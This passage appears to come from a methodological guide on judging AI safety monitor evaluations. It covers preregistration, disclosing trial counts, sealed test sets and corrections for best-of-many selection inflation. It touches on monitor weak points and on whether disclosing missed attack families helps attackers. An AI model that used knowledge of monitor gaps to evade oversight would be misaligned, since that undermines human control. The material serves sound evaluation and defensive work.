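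Disclosure has not become standard in finance. Bailey and López de Prado (2021) write in *Finance Is Not Excused* that medicine increasingly requires researchers to report the results of all trials, while most finance journals do not.

For monitors, the most useful disclosure is a table of every candidate's result on every transcript. A reader can use it to run the bootstrap, the Reality Check or any other correction. The table for 100 candidates and 200 transcripts holds 20,000 ones and zeros, or 2.5 kilobytes, and doesn't need to include the transcripts or the candidates' designs.

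### Preregistration

Preregistration means writing down the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped document before collecting the results. A reader can then tell which choices the team made before it saw any results, but preregistration doesn't remove the inflation from picking the best score.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes registering twice, once before training any model and again before opening the test set. Before the first registration, researchers may explore the data but not look at how inputs relate to the outcome. A monitor team could check its transcripts for length, language and duplicates at that stage, but could not test which layer best separates harmful transcripts from harmless ones.

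| Step | What a monitor team can fix |
|---|---|
| Before scoring any candidate | Labelling rule, data splits, test families, main metric, baseline, selection rule, correction, maximum number of trials |
| Before opening the sealed set | Exact model version, prompt or probe, threshold, planned comparisons, decision rule |

The metric belongs in the first step because choosing it during validation can change the conclusion. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how widely a social media post will spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be close to 100% accurate, mostly because few posts get that many. But one that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. They also interviewed machine learning researchers who had tried the template, and found that several might have reported biased results without it. This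 is encouraging, but the interviews didn't measure how much bias the template prevents.

A team can't specify in advance which design will win or what prompts its engineers will write after reading missed cases. Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose what they have already tried when they register. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one is legitimate, but the chosen prompt may have done well because it happened to fit the pilot data.

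#### Preregistered studies in 2026

*Reproducibility* (2025) recommended preregistration, which AI conferences and journals did not require at the time. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, includes a question about whether developers publicly registered the design before building the evaluation. Several 2026 studies close to safety monitoring used preregistered tests, but none was a search over monitor designs.

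*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) studied ways to detect that one language model has replaced another. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, thresholds and exclusion rules before generating the data for each stage. The data supported their planned claims about the false positive rate and detection, but not their planned claim of better performance when the replacement was a lesser model from the same vendor, which they listed as unconfirmed.

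*Not One Belief* (2026) registered several hypotheses, including that a probe would predict the correctness of a model's answers better than the model's stated confidence did. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero. The study reports this failure and labels nearly everything else exploratory. Hu and Tang also added four runs to the four they had planned for one experiment. They called the combined p-values exploratory because they had decided to continue after seeing the first results.

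Other studies departed from their registered plans and disclosed the changes. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) lists each change with its reason, including a hypothesis it dropped. *IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, shows its registered tests beside the ones it ran. Its plan called for a structured evaluation of every response, but only 245 of the 3,600 responses in the main run received one. *Exploratory As-Analyzed No-Detection of Culturally-Marked Predicate-Triggered PII Amplification* (2026) was meant to measure how much personal information leaked past a guard model. It measured leaks before filtering instead, so it does not call its main result confirmatory.

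A registered test can also depend on earlier exploration. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) discloses that exploratory tests suggested its hypotheses and that its main dataset still includes all 600 items. The researchers accept that this makes their predictions less novel. A monitor team has the same problem if it tests a design on the same transcripts that suggested the design.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids tuning to the test data by testing on models that didn't exist at registration. Its researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered the protocol on 25 March 2026, then ran it on six newer models. A monitor team could commit to testing on the first 200 harmful transcripts it collects after a registered date. Nobody could have tuned a design to those transcripts, but the attacks may have changed in the meantime,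 so a lower score could reflect distribution shift.

### Choosing a procedure

Few teams need every correction. Which ones a team needs depends on how much data it has, whether its search was adaptive, and what decision the result will inform.

#### A small study with few harmful examples

Suppose a team has 30 harmful transcripts and ten independent candidate monitors, each with a true detection rate of 80%. The best monitor will score about 90.5% on average. If the team sealed half of the transcripts for a final test, the detection rate on those 15 would have a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the test could hardly detect the inflation in the best monitor's score.

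The team does better to choose one design in advance, using published work or other data, and test it once on all 30 transcripts. If it has to compare candidates, it should keep the list short, subtract the expected inflation, calculated from the binomial distribution, and call the result exploratory. It can skip clustering, PBO and the bootstrap, because 30 transcripts are too few to show how the candidates' errors overlap. Certification isn't much use either, because even if a single preselected monitor caught all 30, the 90% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be 7.4%.

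#### A large automated search

Automated searches usually involve adaptive reuse, so the team shouldn't base its main result on corrections that assume a fixed list of candidates. These corrections can still give a quick warning, since a lead that disappears after the bootstrap correction probably isn't worth a sealed test.

Most of the effort should go into a large selection set and a sealed test set that the search program can't read. The program also shouldn't be able to change the metric or the labels. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an AI agent that must commit to a statistical test for each hypothesis before it sends any queries. The system stores that plan and reuses it whenever the agent returns to the hypothesis.

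Long searches may need several sealed tests. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a content-generation system, capped the number of changes to the system, kept all failed attempts and ruled out presenting a dataset used for tuning as independent evidence. A monitor team that expects three releases could divide 600 sealed harmful transcripts into three sets and retire each after use. Hu and Tang recommend reporting the held-out score and its standard error next to the score that guided the search.

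#### A decision where a missed case is costly

If an operator wants to drop a second layer of review, the team should freeze one monitor and its threshold, then calculate a certified bound on the miss rate from fresh transcripts. In the filled-in report, the monitor missed 40 of 200 sealed transcripts, which gives a 90% upper bound of 24%. The bound needs no correction for the 100 candidates because none of them had been scored on the sealed set.

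The team can skip the deflated probability and PBO here, because neither gives an upper bound on the miss rate. The time is better spent on new attack families and on testers who try to evade the monitor, because the certificate doesn't cover them.

If the operator has too few harmful transcripts to get a useful bound, they can run the old and new monitors together and act on a flag from either. The combined miss rate can't be higher than the old monitor's, though false alarms could nearly double.

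### Reviewing a report with no trial count

A reviewer often has only the score of the monitor that did best. CFA Institute (2016), in a digest of Harvey and Liu's method for trading strategies, notes that if the number of tests is unknown, the user has to assume one. The table gives the expected inflation in the score for four assumed numbers of tests, with 200 harmful transcripts and a true detection rate of 80%.

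| Assumed independent candidates | Expected inflation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 7.2 points |
| 1,000 | 9.2 points |
| 10,000 | 10.9 points |

The reviewer can choose a row by multiplying the numbers of options the team probably had. A probe study with 32 layers, four ways of combining scores and ten seeds could have produced 1,280 candidates, which corresponds to an inflation of up to 9.4 points. CXO Advisory describes a similar approach in finance that assumes the search was nearly exhaustive and then groups the known trials into independent clusters.

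A reviewer can also estimate how many candidates it would take to reach the reported score by luck. If a single candidate no better than the old monitor would reach that score with probability p, about 0.7/p independent candidates give an even chance that at least one does. When the old monitor is known to detect 80%, it takes only about 100 candidates to reach 87% on 200 transcripts this way. Reaching 92% takes about 280,000, so luck in a fixed list is an unlikely explanation for that score. Harvey and Liu found the same pattern for Sharpe ratios, where a proper correction reduces the highest ones only moderately and the marginal ones heavily.

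Neither calculation accounts for adaptive reuse, as the majority vote of coin-tossing monitors showed. If the team may have used earlier scores to design later monitors, the reviewer needs a result on fresh data. Even 50 new harmful transcripts would help. A monitor that really catches 80% of harmful transcripts would score, on average, 12 points below a reported 92%, which is about twice the standard error for a sample of 50.

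#### Questions and warning signs

Alpha Architect's *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (2018) summarises a checklist for trading research that includes how many variables the researchers tried and whether they started with a hypothesis. Vaccaro suggests that reviewers of AI experiments ask how many configurations the researchers tested and whether they planned the robustness checks. For a monitor, useful questions include:

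- How many candidates did people or programs score on these transcripts, including abandoned ones?
- What did the runner-up and the median candidate score?
- What did the team change after seeing a result on the test data?
- Did the old monitor get the same amount of tuning?
- Why should this design catch attacks that the others miss?

The second question is especially useful if the team kept no log, because developers may remember typical scores better than the number of trials.

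Some signs of selection are visible in the report itself. The team may report an unusual false positive rate, such as 0.7%, or a single seed. It may use different settings for each dataset, or exclude transcripts without giving a rule. A layer that does far better than both neighbours is also suspicious, because neighbouring layers usually hold similar information. Robustness checks can be selected too. As Vaccaro notes, a study that planned to test three models and reports all three gives much stronger evidence than one that tested six and reports the three that worked. All of these signs can have innocent causes, so they justify asking for the log or a fresh test, not rejecting the monitor.

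### Objections to disclosure

*Reproducibility* acknowledges that preregistration can cause stress and lengthen projects, though researchers who have used it generally recommend it. For monitors, the scoring script can do the logging, so the main burdens are planning and setting aside harmful transcripts for testing. Horton and colleagues see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments strengthen the case for registration because they make it easier to try many versions and report one. Vaccaro adds that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with less selective reporting, although the studies researchers choose to register may also differ in kind from those they don't.

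The worry that disclosure helps attackers is more serious. Attackers can use a list of the attack families that a monitor misses to decide what to try, and they can use a published prompt to practise against a copy. But a reader can judge the search without seeing the list or the prompt. The team can publish the number of trials, the distribution of scores and the table of results with the transcripts' names removed, and show the rest to a reviewer in confidence. It should still publish the monitor's score on the worst family, without naming the family, even though attackers will then know that a weak point exists.

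A team can also prove that it had a plan without revealing it, by archiving a hash of the plan (a short code computed from the file). *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) did this for its criteria and the claim it would make for each outcome. All three of its first-stage tests failed, and it followed what it had planned for failure. The study used MD5, but people can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. A monitor team should use a stronger function such as SHA-256 and post the hash somewhere it can't later edit.

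Disclosure might also discourage exploration, because a team that reports 1,000 trials looks worse than one that reports ten. Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore freely if they label the results as exploratory and confirm surprising ones in a separate registered study. A sealed test set gives monitor teams the same freedom. Dishonest teams can still hide trials, but reviewers can avoid rewarding teams that give no number by assuming they tried 1,000 candidates. A team that discloses 100 then reduces its expected inflation from 9.2 points to 7.2.
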